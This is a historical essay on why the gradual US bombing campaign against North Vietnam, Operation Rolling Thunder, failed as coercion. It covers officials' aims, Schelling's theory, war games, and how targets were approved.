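# Operation Rolling Thunder: why the slow widening of bombing targets failed to coerce North Vietnam

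## What was Operation Rolling Thunder, and what was it meant to achieve?

Operation Rolling Thunder was the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam that ran from 2 March 1965 to 31 October 1968. President Lyndon Johnson ordered it to make the communist government in Hanoi stop supporting an insurgency that was close to bringing down South Vietnam, an American ally. The bombing began with a handful of targets in the southern part of North Vietnam and moved north in steps, each chosen by Johnson and his civilian advisers in Washington. The campaign failed, and Kort (2017), in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, points out that even historians who disagree about most of the war agree on this. They disagree about why it failed.

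The campaign was very large. In *Rolling Thunder*, a short account from the US Navy's history office, Cox (2018) counts 152,399 attack sorties (single flights by single aircraft) by the Navy and Marines and 153,784 by the Air Force. He puts the weight of bombs and missiles at 864,000 tons, compared with 653,000 tons of bombs in the whole Korean War. His total is hard to reconcile with Kort's figure of about 880,000 tons for all the bombing of North Vietnam throughout the war, which would leave almost nothing for the heavy raids of 1972. It is more consistent with *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history, which gives roughly a million tons for all the bombing of the North and attributes most of it to Rolling Thunder.

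Aircraft losses are harder to establish. Cox cites a Defense Department announcement of January 1967 that the services had lost 599 aeroplanes and 255 helicopters. That count ends almost twenty-two months before the campaign did and, given the number of helicopters, probably includes losses in South Vietnam, so it is a poor guide to losses in Rolling Thunder itself.

### The setting

The Geneva accords of 1954 had divided Vietnam in two near the 17th parallel. Ho Chi Minh's communists governed the North from Hanoi. Ngo Dinh Diem ruled the South from Saigon with American support until November 1963, when his generals overthrew him and he was murdered. The insurgents fighting the Saigon government belonged to the National Liberation Front; Americans called them the Viet Cong. Hanoi directed and armed them and, increasingly during 1964, sent them regular soldiers along the Ho Chi Minh Trail,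 a network of tracks through Laos.

Hanoi in turn had two patrons. During the war the Soviet Union supplied the heavy equipment, such as fighter aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles and artillery, and China supplied most of the small arms and ammunition. American bombers could not attack the factories that made these arms without starting a far bigger war, and Johnson feared that even a badly judged raid on North Vietnam might bring the Soviet Union or China into the fighting.

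Meanwhile, the South Vietnamese state was collapsing. Kort counts seven governments in 1964 alone. The men who overthrew Diem had replaced thirty-five of his forty-one province chiefs, and by March 1964 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara reported that the chain of political control from the capital down to the villages had disappeared. At Binh Gia, around the New Year of 1965, the Viet Cong virtually destroyed two battalions of South Vietnamese marines. A large part of the air force was on what its officers called "coup alert", waiting for the next attempt to overthrow the government. In late February General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, judged that on current trends the Viet Cong would take over within a year, except for the major towns and bases, which could hold out longer with American help.

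### From reprisal to campaign

The United States first bombed North Vietnam in August 1964, after reports that North Vietnamese patrol boats had attacked US Navy ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Carrier aircraft hit the boats' bases and an oil depot. Johnson presented the raid as a single act of retaliation, and Congress passed a broad resolution supporting him. He was campaigning for election at the time and promising not to widen the war. He did not retaliate when, days before the vote, the Viet Cong shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa, killing five Americans and damaging or destroying twenty-seven bombers.

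Planning continued anyway. The fullest account is *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that the Defense Department compiled in the late 1960s. After the election, a working group under William Bundy, an Assistant Secretary of State, proposed a policy of graduated pressure, which meant starting with small attacks and enlarging them in steps so that the prospect of more would persuade North Vietnam. Johnson approved the plan on 1 December on the condition that serious bombing wait until Saigon had a working government. The American ambassador, Maxwell Taylor, went back to Saigon to offer the bombing as a reward for forming one.

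No stable government emerged in South Vietnam. By February 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser and William's brother, was arguing that the existing one was good enough, since it could at least sign orders and put its name to a joint policy. Bombing, which in December had been meant as a reward for achieving stability, was now a way to keep an unstable South Vietnam from collapsing.

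The occasion for bombing came on 7 February, when Viet Cong raiders attacked an American barracks at Pleiku and a helicopter base nearby. They wounded 137 Americans, nine of whom died. Within fourteen hours, forty-nine Navy jets had bombed a North Vietnamese barracks at Dong Hoi, although the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was visiting Hanoi. Planners had already prepared this reprisal, code-named Flaming Dart. Three days later the Viet Cong blew up a billet at Qui Nhon, killing twenty-three more Americans, and a second, larger Flaming Dart raid followed.

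Only the first of the two February raids was strictly retaliatory, though Kort describes both that way. In explaining the second, the White House avoided the words "reprisal" and "retaliation", listed ordinary Viet Cong attacks, and spoke of a response to continued aggression. The change was deliberate, according to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*. Reprisals would have let the Viet Cong decide when the Americans bombed and how hard, whereas a response to "aggression" in general could continue for as long as Washington liked and grow at whatever rate it chose.

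On 13 February Johnson approved "measured and limited air action" against military targets in the North, to be carried out jointly with the South Vietnamese and, for the time being, south of the 19th parallel. The raids did not begin for more than two weeks. A colonel in Saigon launched a coup the day before the first strike was due. Washington also held back while Britain sounded out the Soviet Union about reviving the Geneva conference, and then bad weather caused further delay. The first raid, on 2 March, was called Rolling Thunder V because the planners had scrapped the earlier ones. In it, 104 American aircraft attacked an ammunition depot at Xom Bang while nineteen South Vietnamese planes bombed a naval base. The next raid came twelve days later, and the attacks became a regular weekly programme only from 19 March.

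### What officials wanted from it

The terms coercion, punishment and denial help in sorting out the aims. Coercion means using threats or limited force to make an opponent change its behaviour while it could still refuse. Warning Hanoi that the bombers will come farther north next month unless it recalls its soldiers is coercion, but conquering North Vietnam would not be, because nobody would be left who could refuse. Punishment is coercion that makes refusal more harmful to the opponent by damaging things it values. Wrecking a steel mill, for example, deprives the government of something it prizes but leaves its army able to fight on as before. Denial is coercion that makes the opponent's military plan unworkable, for instance by cutting so many bridges and burning so many trucks that the troops at the front run out of ammunition.

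The late-1964 plan for Rolling Thunder had three stated objectives: to signal American resolve, to raise morale in Saigon, and to impose costs on the North. The underlying hope was that bombing would strengthen a very weak bargaining position enough to make a negotiated settlement possible. Almost all of Johnson's senior advisers on Vietnam favoured a sustained campaign, though not all for the same reasons.

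McGeorge Bundy cared most about the bombing's effect on the South. In the memorandum he wrote on the flight home from Saigon, just after the attack on Pleiku, he called influencing Hanoi's will an important but longer-range purpose. The immediate targets, he wrote, were "in the minds of the South Vietnamese" and in those of the Viet Cong. He thought bombing would give Saigon hope, give the Americans more say in how Saigon fought, and discourage the guerrillas. He put the chance of changing the course of the war somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, a range that suggests he was very unsure. But he added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", because the United States could at least show that it had tried.

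Taylor reversed the order of the objectives. In a cable that month he put the will of the leaders in Hanoi first, South Vietnamese morale second, and physical damage last. He thought damage mattered as a measure of the leaders' discomfort, and did not believe it would decide whether the North could go on supplying the Viet Cong. When bad weather held up a raid on an ammunition depot in March, he complained that Washington was too attached to the depot, because bombing almost any target north of the 19th parallel would send the message just as well. His approach was almost purely one of punishment, with most of the punishment to come later.

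The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also thought that bombing could break Hanoi's will, but only if it did serious damage. They wanted to use the greatest practicable force in a short time. The air chiefs especially urged a sharp-blow plan, which would have struck all the major targets in the North within a few weeks. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* explains that they believed the Viet Cong could not keep fighting without Northern support, so destroying the North's ability to provide it would decide the war in the South. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, accepted gradual steps but objected to the word "reprisal". He wanted steady, relentless pressure until Hanoi found the damage unacceptable.

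In the spring a fourth aim, interdiction, took over. Interdiction is a form of denial that involves attacking roads, railways, bridges and vehicles to cut the flow of men and supplies. The Joint Chiefs had pressed for it since February, planners built the early April attacks around it, and at the end of April McNamara used maps and photographs to present it to the press as the purpose of the bombing. By then the main officials had lowered their expectations. At a conference in Honolulu on 20 April, none of them thought Hanoi would come to terms in less than six months. They now expected a settlement to come at least as much from Viet Cong failure on the ground in the South as from pain in the North. They agreed to hold the bombing at roughly its existing level, with American ground troops to carry more of the burden.

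Because the bombing had so many aims, officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same raid. On 17 February McNamara noted that the first four missions, totalling 267 sorties, had targeted 491 buildings and destroyed 47. He was "quite satisfied" because the main purpose had been to communicate resolve, but in the same memorandum he warned that future messages of this kind would be unconvincing unless the bombs did more damage. The first month of Rolling Thunder also had mixed results. At the end of March, American officials in Saigon thought the strikes had lifted morale, at least for a while, which was Bundy's main aim. Taylor had wanted Hanoi to give way, but Washington could see no sign of that.

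Calling Rolling Thunder a failure therefore requires a test of success. For a coercive campaign, the natural test is whether the opponent complied, which depends on what was demanded of it.

### What Washington asked of Hanoi

Taylor set out the terms for stopping the bombing in a cable of 11 February. North Vietnam was to observe the Geneva accords of 1954 on Vietnam and of 1962 on Laos. In practice, it had to stop sending men and supplies south and end the Viet Cong's armed insurgency. In return, the United States would go back to the limits that the 1954 accords set on its military personnel in the South. Saigon would open trade talks with the North, and both allies would promise not to use force to upset the accords as they applied to the North. Viet Cong fighters could go north unarmed, or lay down their weapons and receive an amnesty. Each concession depended on a judgement that Hanoi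 was already complying.

*The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* likens these terms to a "cease and desist" order and calls them, from the communists' point of view, tantamount to a demand for surrender, mainly because of the state of the war. Hanoi and its allies held sway over more than half of South Vietnam and could see the government there crumbling. The Americans were asking them to abandon a war they were winning in exchange for an end to air raids that had so far destroyed some barracks and depots. The United States offered no compromise. William Bundy expected that the Soviets or the Canadians might ask whether the bombing would stop in return for some moderation by the Viet Cong, and he wrote in advance that this was "clearly unacceptable". The terms also gave the Viet Cong no share of power in the South. In April, McGeorge Bundy's list of what the United States should try to get for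 its bargaining cards included the dissolution of the organised Viet Cong forces, military and political.

American officials understandably saw their demands as modest. In February they told the Chinese that they did not want to take North Vietnam's territory or destroy its government. In March a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, read the same assurance to a North Vietnamese officer in Hanoi, who replied that it contained nothing new. American aims toward the North were limited, but Hanoi was fighting for the South, where those aims were close to total.

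Johnson softened his tone in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April. He offered discussions without preconditions and a billion dollars of American investment in the region, which might also benefit the North, but he still required an independent South Vietnam. The next day North Vietnam's premier, Pham Van Dong, presented four points as the only correct basis for a settlement. Neither side found the other's terms acceptable.

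At least one planner, William Bundy, expected this. In an unfinished memorandum of 18 February, twelve days before the first Rolling Thunder raid, he wrote that Hanoi would almost certainly not feel any early pressure to negotiate or call off the war. He thought the most likely prospect was a long stretch without much risk of escalation "but equally without any give by Hanoi".

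## Why did officials expect a slow widening of targets to work?

William Bundy favoured starting the raids even though he expected nothing from the first ones, because under graduated pressure the early bombs were mainly a warning of what would follow. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had moved into the study of war, set out the best-known version of this idea in *Arms and Influence*. The book appeared in 1966, a year after the bombing began, but most of its material had come out earlier.

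### Damage done and damage still to come

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force, which an army uses to take what it wants or hold what it has, whatever the enemy prefers. Unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve".

If a government has two power stations and bombers destroy the first, giving in won't restore it, so its loss is no reason to give in. The government does have a reason if it believes that giving in will save the second station and that refusing will get it bombed. The destruction of the first station matters only as evidence of what will happen to the second.

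American officials came to speak of the valuable installations around Hanoi much as Schelling wrote about hostages, who are worth more to their captor alive than dead. Schelling considered hostages the purest form of the power to hurt. He describes how Genghis Khan made captives, including children and old men, march ahead of his army so that anyone who resisted would endanger them first.

Schelling set conditions for coercion to work. The coercer has to know what the opponent treasures and what scares him. The opponent has to know which behaviour will bring the violence and which will stop it, and believe that complying will spare him. Complying must also be less bad for him than the pain. An essay on Schelling in Military Strategy Magazine draws two more conditions from the rest of the book. The coercer must be able and willing to carry out the threat, and must give the opponent a definite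 and adequate time to comply.

He also saw that bombs can terrify people on the ground without coercing their rulers. During the raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic, but a few casualties were not going to change his decisions. His government saw the bombs mostly as a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go.

### The calculation, with invented numbers

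A small calculation shows what graduated pressure depended on. Suppose a government yields only if

p × D > V

where p is the chance, in its own estimate, that the attacker will carry out the rest of the threat if it refuses. D is the damage still threatened, and V is the value of fighting on rather than accepting the terms on offer, so harsher terms make V larger. The calculation assumes that the attacks stop if the government complies. Every number in the table is invented, and none is an estimate for North Vietnam.

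| Invented case | p | D | p × D | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 40 | Yields |
| After repeated restraint | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 40 | Fights on |
| After dispersal and destruction | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 40 | Fights on |
| After both | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 40 | Fights on |

In the second case, the attacker has hinted for months that it will bomb the capital next but has stopped short each time, so the government has lowered its estimate of p. In the third, bombs have destroyed 20 units of what the government valued, and it has moved another 20 (fuel, machinery, people) out of reach. Losing the first 20 has already hurt the government, but they no longer give it a reason to yield.

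Restraint need not lower p. If the attacker announces a series of steps and carries out each one on time, every step makes the next more believable, which is roughly what the advocates of graduated pressure hoped for. But the attacker has to keep escalating, and each step uses up some of D.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked for the Pentagon on Vietnam in 1964 and 1965 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had analysed coercion in similar terms since the 1950s. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) calls the point at which an opponent would give way its "critical risk". In the notation above, that is V divided by D, which is 0.40 at the outset and about 0.67 once D has fallen to 60. The coercer has to raise the risk that the opponent perceives above that figure. Ellsberg thought North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been over Cuba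 in 1962, and that the risk it perceived was much lower. He also thought the United States could do very little to change either.

If V is 120 and D is still 100, even certain destruction is not enough, because p cannot exceed 1. The attacker would have to lower V, either by softening its terms or by convincing the government that it could not win the war. The second method is denial, and more threats against power stations do nothing to convince the government of that.

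Military Strategy Magazine quotes Schelling's later complaint that the Viet Cong "weren't rational" because the Americans could not convince them that America would tolerate more pain. That seems wrong by his own logic, since an opponent that values its aim above everything the bombers can reach is rational to refuse. The essay makes a fairer, broader objection that Schelling's bargaining model leaves out warlike passion and the possibility that one side will endure any amount of harm. A very large V can represent that willingness to endure harm, but an attacker still has to find out how large V is before the bombing starts.

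### How far did Schelling influence the plan?

Schelling's ideas would have reached the government mainly through John McNaughton, the Assistant Secretary of Defense who did much of the Pentagon's civilian planning on Vietnam. Schelling advised him on the strategic direction of the war, including Rolling Thunder. Some writers have put great weight on this connection. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in an article excerpted by the History News Network, wrote that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's ideas in early 1964, when they were looking for ways to escalate military action.

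The evidence that Schelling's theories shaped the bombing is thin. Military Strategy Magazine says the full extent of his involvement is unclear, and only presumes that his theories shaped what McNaughton expected from the bombing. Schelling denied that his theories had directly influenced American Cold War policy. His biographer, Robert Dodge, has vigorously disputed Kaplan's account of the episode.

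Ellsberg, who was well placed to know, thought it "highly unlikely" that officials had consciously applied Schelling's theory. Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, both advisers to Kennedy and Johnson, had proposed a coercive policy of this kind as a contingency in 1961, and both were still influential in 1964. Ellsberg thought Schelling had put into general form what many people in and around the government already believed. Officials facing a particular conflict could easily invent the specific version themselves. They also knew about complications that the theorists ignored, which suggests they weren't applying the theory blindly.

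Graduated pressure would probably have been among the options even without Schelling. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964), a policy statement from before the November planning, had already ordered preparations for a programme of "Graduated Overt Military Pressure" against North Vietnam, to be ready at thirty days' notice. Schelling may still have influenced how McNaughton phrased or refined the plan.

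Schelling at first liked what he saw, and described the raid after the Gulf of Tonkin incident as "an expressive bit of repartee", a message delivered by pilots rather than speechwriters. But Herman Kahn, the other well-known theorist of escalation, feared that the Tonkin raid and the Cuban missile crisis had made some policy-makers overconfident that they could control events.

### The lesson officials took from Cuba

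The Cuban missile crisis probably taught the men around Johnson more than any book did. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. McNamara had argued for the blockade as limited pressure that the president could increase as needed while keeping control of events. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to attack every military target in Cuba with about five hundred sorties. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, had also backed an air attack, which he considered the only effective method. After the blockade worked, he called it a "hundred-to-one shot" that had succeeded.

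Two years after the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs were again insisting that only a massive attack would do, and McNamara and McGeorge Bundy had good reason to remember hearing this before. Henry Brandon had suggested a connection between the crisis and the gradual bombing of North Vietnam. Ellsberg, who had taken part in both episodes, doubted it at first. He changed his mind after going back to Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, where McNamara's case for the blockade closely resembled the case for gradual bombing. Ellsberg inferred the connection from this similarity and produced no document in which McNamara or Bundy said he was copying Cuba.

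If officials were using the Cuban missile crisis as a model, it was a bad one. The Americans could photograph the missiles in Cuba, and Khrushchev plainly controlled them. He could ship them home without endangering his government, and if he refused, the Americans believed they could quickly destroy them. Kennedy also made a precise demand, delivered a private ultimatum, and offered to remove American missiles from Turkey in return.

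In Vietnam the Americans wanted Hanoi to withdraw men who were already living among the population of the South, and to call off a struggle that Hanoi considered vital. The United States could punish North Vietnam for refusing, and its troops could keep the Viet Cong out of the cities, but it could not remove the infiltrators itself. Ellsberg adds that during 1964 Washington never gave Hanoi precise demands, partly because officials disagreed about what they wanted and did not want to commit to terms they might later compromise on. Hanoi therefore lacked a clear idea of what would make the violence stop, which was one of the things Schelling thought essential.

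A threat had been enough in 1962, but the planners believed that threats alone would not move Hanoi, so they concluded that the message would have to include bombing. Ellsberg argues that they should have asked why threats were so weak. In his view, the high stakes for Hanoi and the doubtful support of the American public would weaken the bombing for the same reasons they weakened the threats.

### The three options of November 1964

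The choice took shape in the autumn. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a paper from October lists five possible courses, the last of which was to continue existing programmes, add actions "to convey a believable threat of force", and then negotiate. In November the paper went to William Bundy's working group, which reduced the choice to three. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* preserves his outline:

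- Option A was to carry on as before, with reprisals for any further spectacular attack like the one on Bien Hoa.
- Option B was a "hard/fast squeeze", a systematic programme of attacks on the North, growing in intensity. Negotiation would not be the immediate goal.
- Option C was a slow, controlled squeeze that would gradually increase operations against the North in order to bring about negotiations.

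Bundy called Option C a "complex and sophisticated alternative that would require a high degree of control". Some of the officials present probably saw that as a point in its favor.

The list of options already left out both extremes. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, the group rejected withdrawal almost without considering it, because it conflicted with the existing commitment to a non-communist South. It also set aside massive intervention, essentially what the Joint Chiefs had recommended early in the deliberations, as too risky and too costly. Option B was closer to the Joint Chiefs' thinking than Option C, but Bundy described even B as building up over time.

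McNaughton called the slow option "progressive squeeze-and-talk". Much of its appeal came from the choice he said it would give the United States "at any point to proceed or not, to escalate or not". Advisers who hoped for early talks and advisers who expected to end up bombing Hanoi could both support it, because it left open what the talks would cover and when they would begin. Ellsberg thought this vagueness was one reason the option attracted such a mixed coalition.

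But the freedom to stop also made the threat less convincing, because Hanoi could hope that Johnson would decline to take the next step. He had already given it some grounds for hope during the election campaign by promising not to widen the war and by not responding to the Bien Hoa attack. At Christmas, after the election, he also did not respond to the bombing of the Brink Hotel, which housed American officers in Saigon. Ellsberg thought that Hanoi would have inferred more from the fact that Johnson found it politically useful to campaign against a larger war than from any particular signal.

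### Keeping the hostage alive

Officials at the Honolulu conference of 20 April 1965 made explicit another attraction of the slow squeeze. They dealt mainly with troop deployments and gave pressure on the North a smaller part in the war, but they agreed that simply repeating the existing strikes would supply enough pressure. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* also records a warning from the conference that destroying what was valuable in the "Hanoi do-not", the closed area around the capital, would "kill the hostage".

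This was Schelling's argument, whether or not anyone at Honolulu got it from him. North Vietnam was a poor agricultural country with few targets that its leaders would badly miss. If the bombers destroyed those early, Washington would have little left to threaten by the time the Viet Cong began to falter in the South. The conference's strategy was to break the will of Hanoi and the Viet Cong by denying them victory on the ground, which in terms of the calculation meant preserving D until V fell.

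The Honolulu plan was coherent, but it did little to convince North Vietnam that the United States would eventually bomb Hanoi. In February and March, Taylor and Admiral Sharp had urged a steadily rising campaign, with Taylor calling for raids that would march relentlessly north. Such a campaign would at least have made an attack on Hanoi look closer each week. The Honolulu plan kept the threat to Hanoi but stopped moving the raids toward it. After enough months of bombing at the same level, the North Vietnamese might reasonably conclude that the Americans had no intention of carrying out the threat.

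Johnson and his advisers also feared drawing China into the war, which gave them a separate reason to avoid bombing Hanoi, so the hostage argument was probably not decisive on its own. Restraint that they would have practised anyway could now be described as strategy, and it is difficult to say how much of it the theory caused.

### The sharp-blow plan and its own assumption

The rival approach started from a list of 94 fixed targets that the Joint Chiefs had drawn up in 1964. The air chiefs wanted to destroy them in one short campaign, with proposals ranging from 16 to 28 days, or between three and six targets a day. Rolling Thunder opened with strikes on two targets, followed by a twelve-day gap.

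The Joint Chiefs wanted a "sharp sudden blow" that would immediately hit targets the gradual plan held back, including the port of Haiphong and Phuc Yen, an airfield near Hanoi. On the simple model, leaders in Hanoi could not mistake such an attack for a bluff and would have little time to move fuel and machinery out of the way.

If Hanoi had not given in by the twenty-ninth day of the sharp-blow plan, the United States would already have destroyed most of what it had been threatening. It would then have had to threaten something beyond the target list, such as attacks on the population of the cities or the dikes that protected the rice fields, or an invasion. The plan could therefore work only if the shock of the attack broke Hanoi's will within those few weeks or the physical damage crippled its war in the South.

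The Joint Chiefs firmly believed that heavy bombing would affect Hanoi's will. This was as much a guess about the North Vietnamese leaders' thinking as the civilians' theory was, though the Chiefs held it with more confidence. In a 2019 study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Tami Davis Biddle argues that successful coercion requires detailed knowledge of the people being coerced, and that Americans have tended to assume numbers and power can substitute for it. Her criticism applies to both camps in 1964, which argued at length about how fast to bomb but knew far less about how much bombing Hanoi would accept for the sake of the South.

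### SIGMA II-64 and the doubts

Officials had one way to test their assumptions in advance. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten political and military simulations on Southeast Asia, called the Sigma games. Jacob Ganz, who wrote his master's thesis on them, explains the method in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded panel discussion. Teams representing governments received a crisis scenario and wrote messages setting out their political and military moves. A control team of experts judged the results, updated the scenario and asked for another round. A game usually covered two to four months of simulated time, and everyone met at the end to argue about what had happened.

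SIGMA II-64, played in the autumn of 1964, had a blue team for the United States and South Vietnam and a red team for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong. The spring game, SIGMA I-64, had included a third team for China. Unusually senior officials took part in the series, including McGeorge Bundy, the CIA director John McCone, General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that year, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

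*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a war game in which bombing did not work. It draws on the recollections of Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who had led a related study. In the game Johnson described, Hanoi responded to the bombing by sending more troops into the South. At the end, the American team was still bombing, and South Vietnam was in a worse state than ever.

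Kempster may have mixed details from the two games held in 1964. He places the game in late summer, which points to SIGMA II-64, but he calls Wheeler, who led Hanoi's team in his version, the Army's chief of staff, a post Wheeler had left by then. The main finding holds either way, because *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that bombing failed to bring Hanoi to terms in game after game. One game director concluded in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up the pressure in the South. That conclusion concerned South Vietnamese forces, not the full use of American air power.

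LeMay, Bundy and McNamara all attacked the games as useless or biased. One complaint was that they did not give "sufficient weight to airpower". McNamara objected that they emphasized human emotion at the expense of rational calculations of damage. The first complaint has some merit. The control team decided what each raid achieved, so the outcome partly reflected what its members already believed about bombing and could not prove them right. But the games could still have prompted the players to ask what evidence they had for believing the opposite.

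McCone and George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, both recorded that the war games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in 1964 to ask why they were considering air action against the North when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But in April 1965, with the campaign under way, McCone supported sending American troops to fight in the South only if the air strikes became heavy enough to really hurt the North.

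Robert Johnson's study had reached a similar result by ordinary analysis. Rostow, who then ran the State Department's policy planning staff, commissioned it to test whether Hanoi would give up the war to save its industry from American bombers. Johnson's committee doubted this from the beginning. Its members thought bombing might, at best, give Washington and Saigon time to work on problems they had so far failed to solve. They also warned that the South Vietnamese government might collapse during the escalation, and that the war could cause serious political trouble in the United States. Rostow still became one of the leading supporters of escalation.

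It is uncertain whether the president saw any of this. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results of the games got past McNamara to Lyndon Johnson. Robert Johnson said he had been assured that officials at the highest levels read his report, and he thought the president had probably read it too.

Few of the civilians who chose graduated pressure were confident that it would succeed. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* quotes an assessment in which they gave such action "some faint hope" of really improving the situation. According to Robert Johnson, they went ahead because they felt they had no alternative. They would not accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to an early communist takeover, and his own committee, despite its doubts about bombing, could not suggest another strategy that might prevent one.

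## Who chose the targets, and how was one approved?

William Bundy warned in November 1964 that a slow squeeze would require tight control. In practice, this meant Johnson approved the most important targets himself. A proposal to bomb a depot or power station started with commanders in the Pacific, went through the Joint Chiefs and two civilian departments, and reached the president as a single sheet of paper.

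### From Pacific Command to the White House

According to Parks in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, the Air Force command in Saigon and the Navy's carrier force drew up the first list of targets and compared their proposals in a joint committee. Admiral Sharp's Pacific Command in Hawaii reviewed the list and sent it to the Joint Chiefs, who ranked the targets, wrote out the military case for each and weighed the political effects of attacking it. The Chiefs often left out targets they expected civilian officials to refuse, to draw attention to others that were equally important.

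Sometimes the Joint Chiefs disagreed with Sharp. In June 1967 General Wheeler, their chairman, turned down five fertiliser plants as targets. He did not think they were worth attacking, and they had probably lost their electricity anyway (Cosmas 2009, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968*).

The Joint Chiefs sent the list to McNamara, who gave it to International Security Affairs, the civilian office that John McNaughton headed. Its staff assessed each target separately, revised the military's estimates of civilian deaths and aircraft losses, and proposed conditions for the attack. Parks complains that the staff raised the estimates without consulting the military's experts and missed how one target depended on another.

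His example is a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year. The military wanted to bomb it because North Vietnam ran 15,000 trucks on its supply routes and had few tyres in reserve. The civilians objected that the factory made only thirty tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer. That comparison was irrelevant, but the factory may still have mattered less than the military thought. It made less than one tyre per truck each year, so the trucks probably already relied mainly on imported tyres.

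After McNamara approved the revised list, the State Department checked that it would not interfere with any peace initiative. McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk then discussed the list and sent it to the White House.

Johnson usually made the final choice at his Tuesday lunch, an informal meeting with McNamara, Rusk, his press secretary and his national security adviser (first McGeorge Bundy, later Walt Rostow). Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, adds that Johnson's friends, such as the lawyers Clark Clifford and Abe Fortas, often joined them. After the meal they went through the target sheets, which covered each target's military value, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the likely civilian casualties and the danger to third-country nationals. According to Parks, everyone present graded each target on all four, they averaged the grades,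 and Johnson picked the targets.

The group could also decide the date and time of an attack, the number of aircraft, their routes in and out, their weapons, and whether pilots could return to a target they had missed. When Johnson approved raids on the oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, the White House told the military to wait for clear skies, use experienced pilots where possible, and approach along a single line that avoided populated areas. Pilots could attack missile and gun sites only outside those areas. Johnson also limited the total number of sorties over the North, raising the monthly limit from 13,200 to 14,500 in February 1967.

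The Joint Chiefs then sent the order to Sharp, who passed it to his commanders. But the lunch guests did not publish the results of their meetings and sometimes left with different ideas of what Johnson had decided. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* reports that commanders received conflicting guidance as a result. Pilots could attack moving convoys but not a road or bridge with no traffic on it, and nobody gave them a precise definition of a moving target.

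### Nine targets accepted, nine deferred

In January 1967, for example, Rostow passed on Rusk and McNamara's advice on the Joint Chiefs' proposals for Rolling Thunder 53 in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*. By then each number stood for a programme of targets, not a single raid. A handwritten note by Rostow, dated 23 January, records that he had told the Defense and State departments of the decision. That was a Monday, so Johnson apparently did not wait for the Tuesday lunch to decide.

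The two secretaries accepted nine targets, all of them barracks, ammunition dumps or supply depots. They deferred another nine: a major ammunition depot near Haiphong, the steel plant, the cement plant and six power plants. They feared that bombing the ammunition depot would kill many civilians. They also wanted to wait until after Tet, the lunar new year in February, and to see whether the secret contacts with Hanoi made progress. On 20 January, American diplomats in Moscow had given the North Vietnamese a list of possible subjects for talks.

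The Joint Chiefs had asked to extend the Navy's attacks on coastal traffic north to the 20th parallel, but the secretaries kept the limit at the 19th. The secretaries also wanted aircraft to strike no more than three of the new targets a week, whatever the weather, "to avoid the image of an accelerated, intensive, and concerted campaign". The air chiefs' plan for a sharp blow had called for at least three a day.

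This is hard to reconcile with graduated pressure, because officials were now trying to keep the raids from looking like an escalation.

Rostow agreed with the secretaries. He thought that attacking new kinds of target, or an accident near Hanoi, might weaken the American negotiating record. He also wanted Johnson to hear a systematic argument about strategy in the North before going further, so that the president could decide "something more fundamental than merely adding a few targets to the existing list". Nearly two years into the campaign, the president's adviser was in effect complaining that the administration was choosing targets without having settled what bombing them was meant to achieve.

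Rostow also suggested changing "should" to "will" in the standing order that strike aircraft "should" avoid flying over the prohibited zone around Hanoi. Johnson ticked the boxes for the secretaries' advice and for the new word. McNamara was unavailable and McNaughton was out of town, so Rostow passed Johnson's decision to another Pentagon official, Townsend Hoopes.

Bad weather then kept the bombers away from six of the nine approved targets. On 23 February Johnson authorised those six again, along with the steel plant and four power plants. By 22 April, according to Cosmas, Johnson had added two more power plants, the cement plant and the Haiphong ammunition depot. The secretaries' objections had delayed these attacks by one to three months.

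### Why approve so little at a time?

The Joint Chiefs had wanted Johnson to approve a whole campaign in advance. They proposed twelve weeks of attacks: two weeks on supply routes south of the 20th parallel, six on the roads and railways to China, two on ports and supply dumps, and two on industry outside populated areas. McNamara's General Counsel confirmed that the 94 targets on the Chiefs' list were lawful, but McNamara and Johnson refused to adopt the list or the timetable.

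Washington approved the first strikes individually and later moved to packages that covered one or two weeks (Van Staaveren, *The Air Campaign Against North Vietnam, 1966*, 1968). By 1967 a programme could run for a month or more, with Johnson adding targets during that time.

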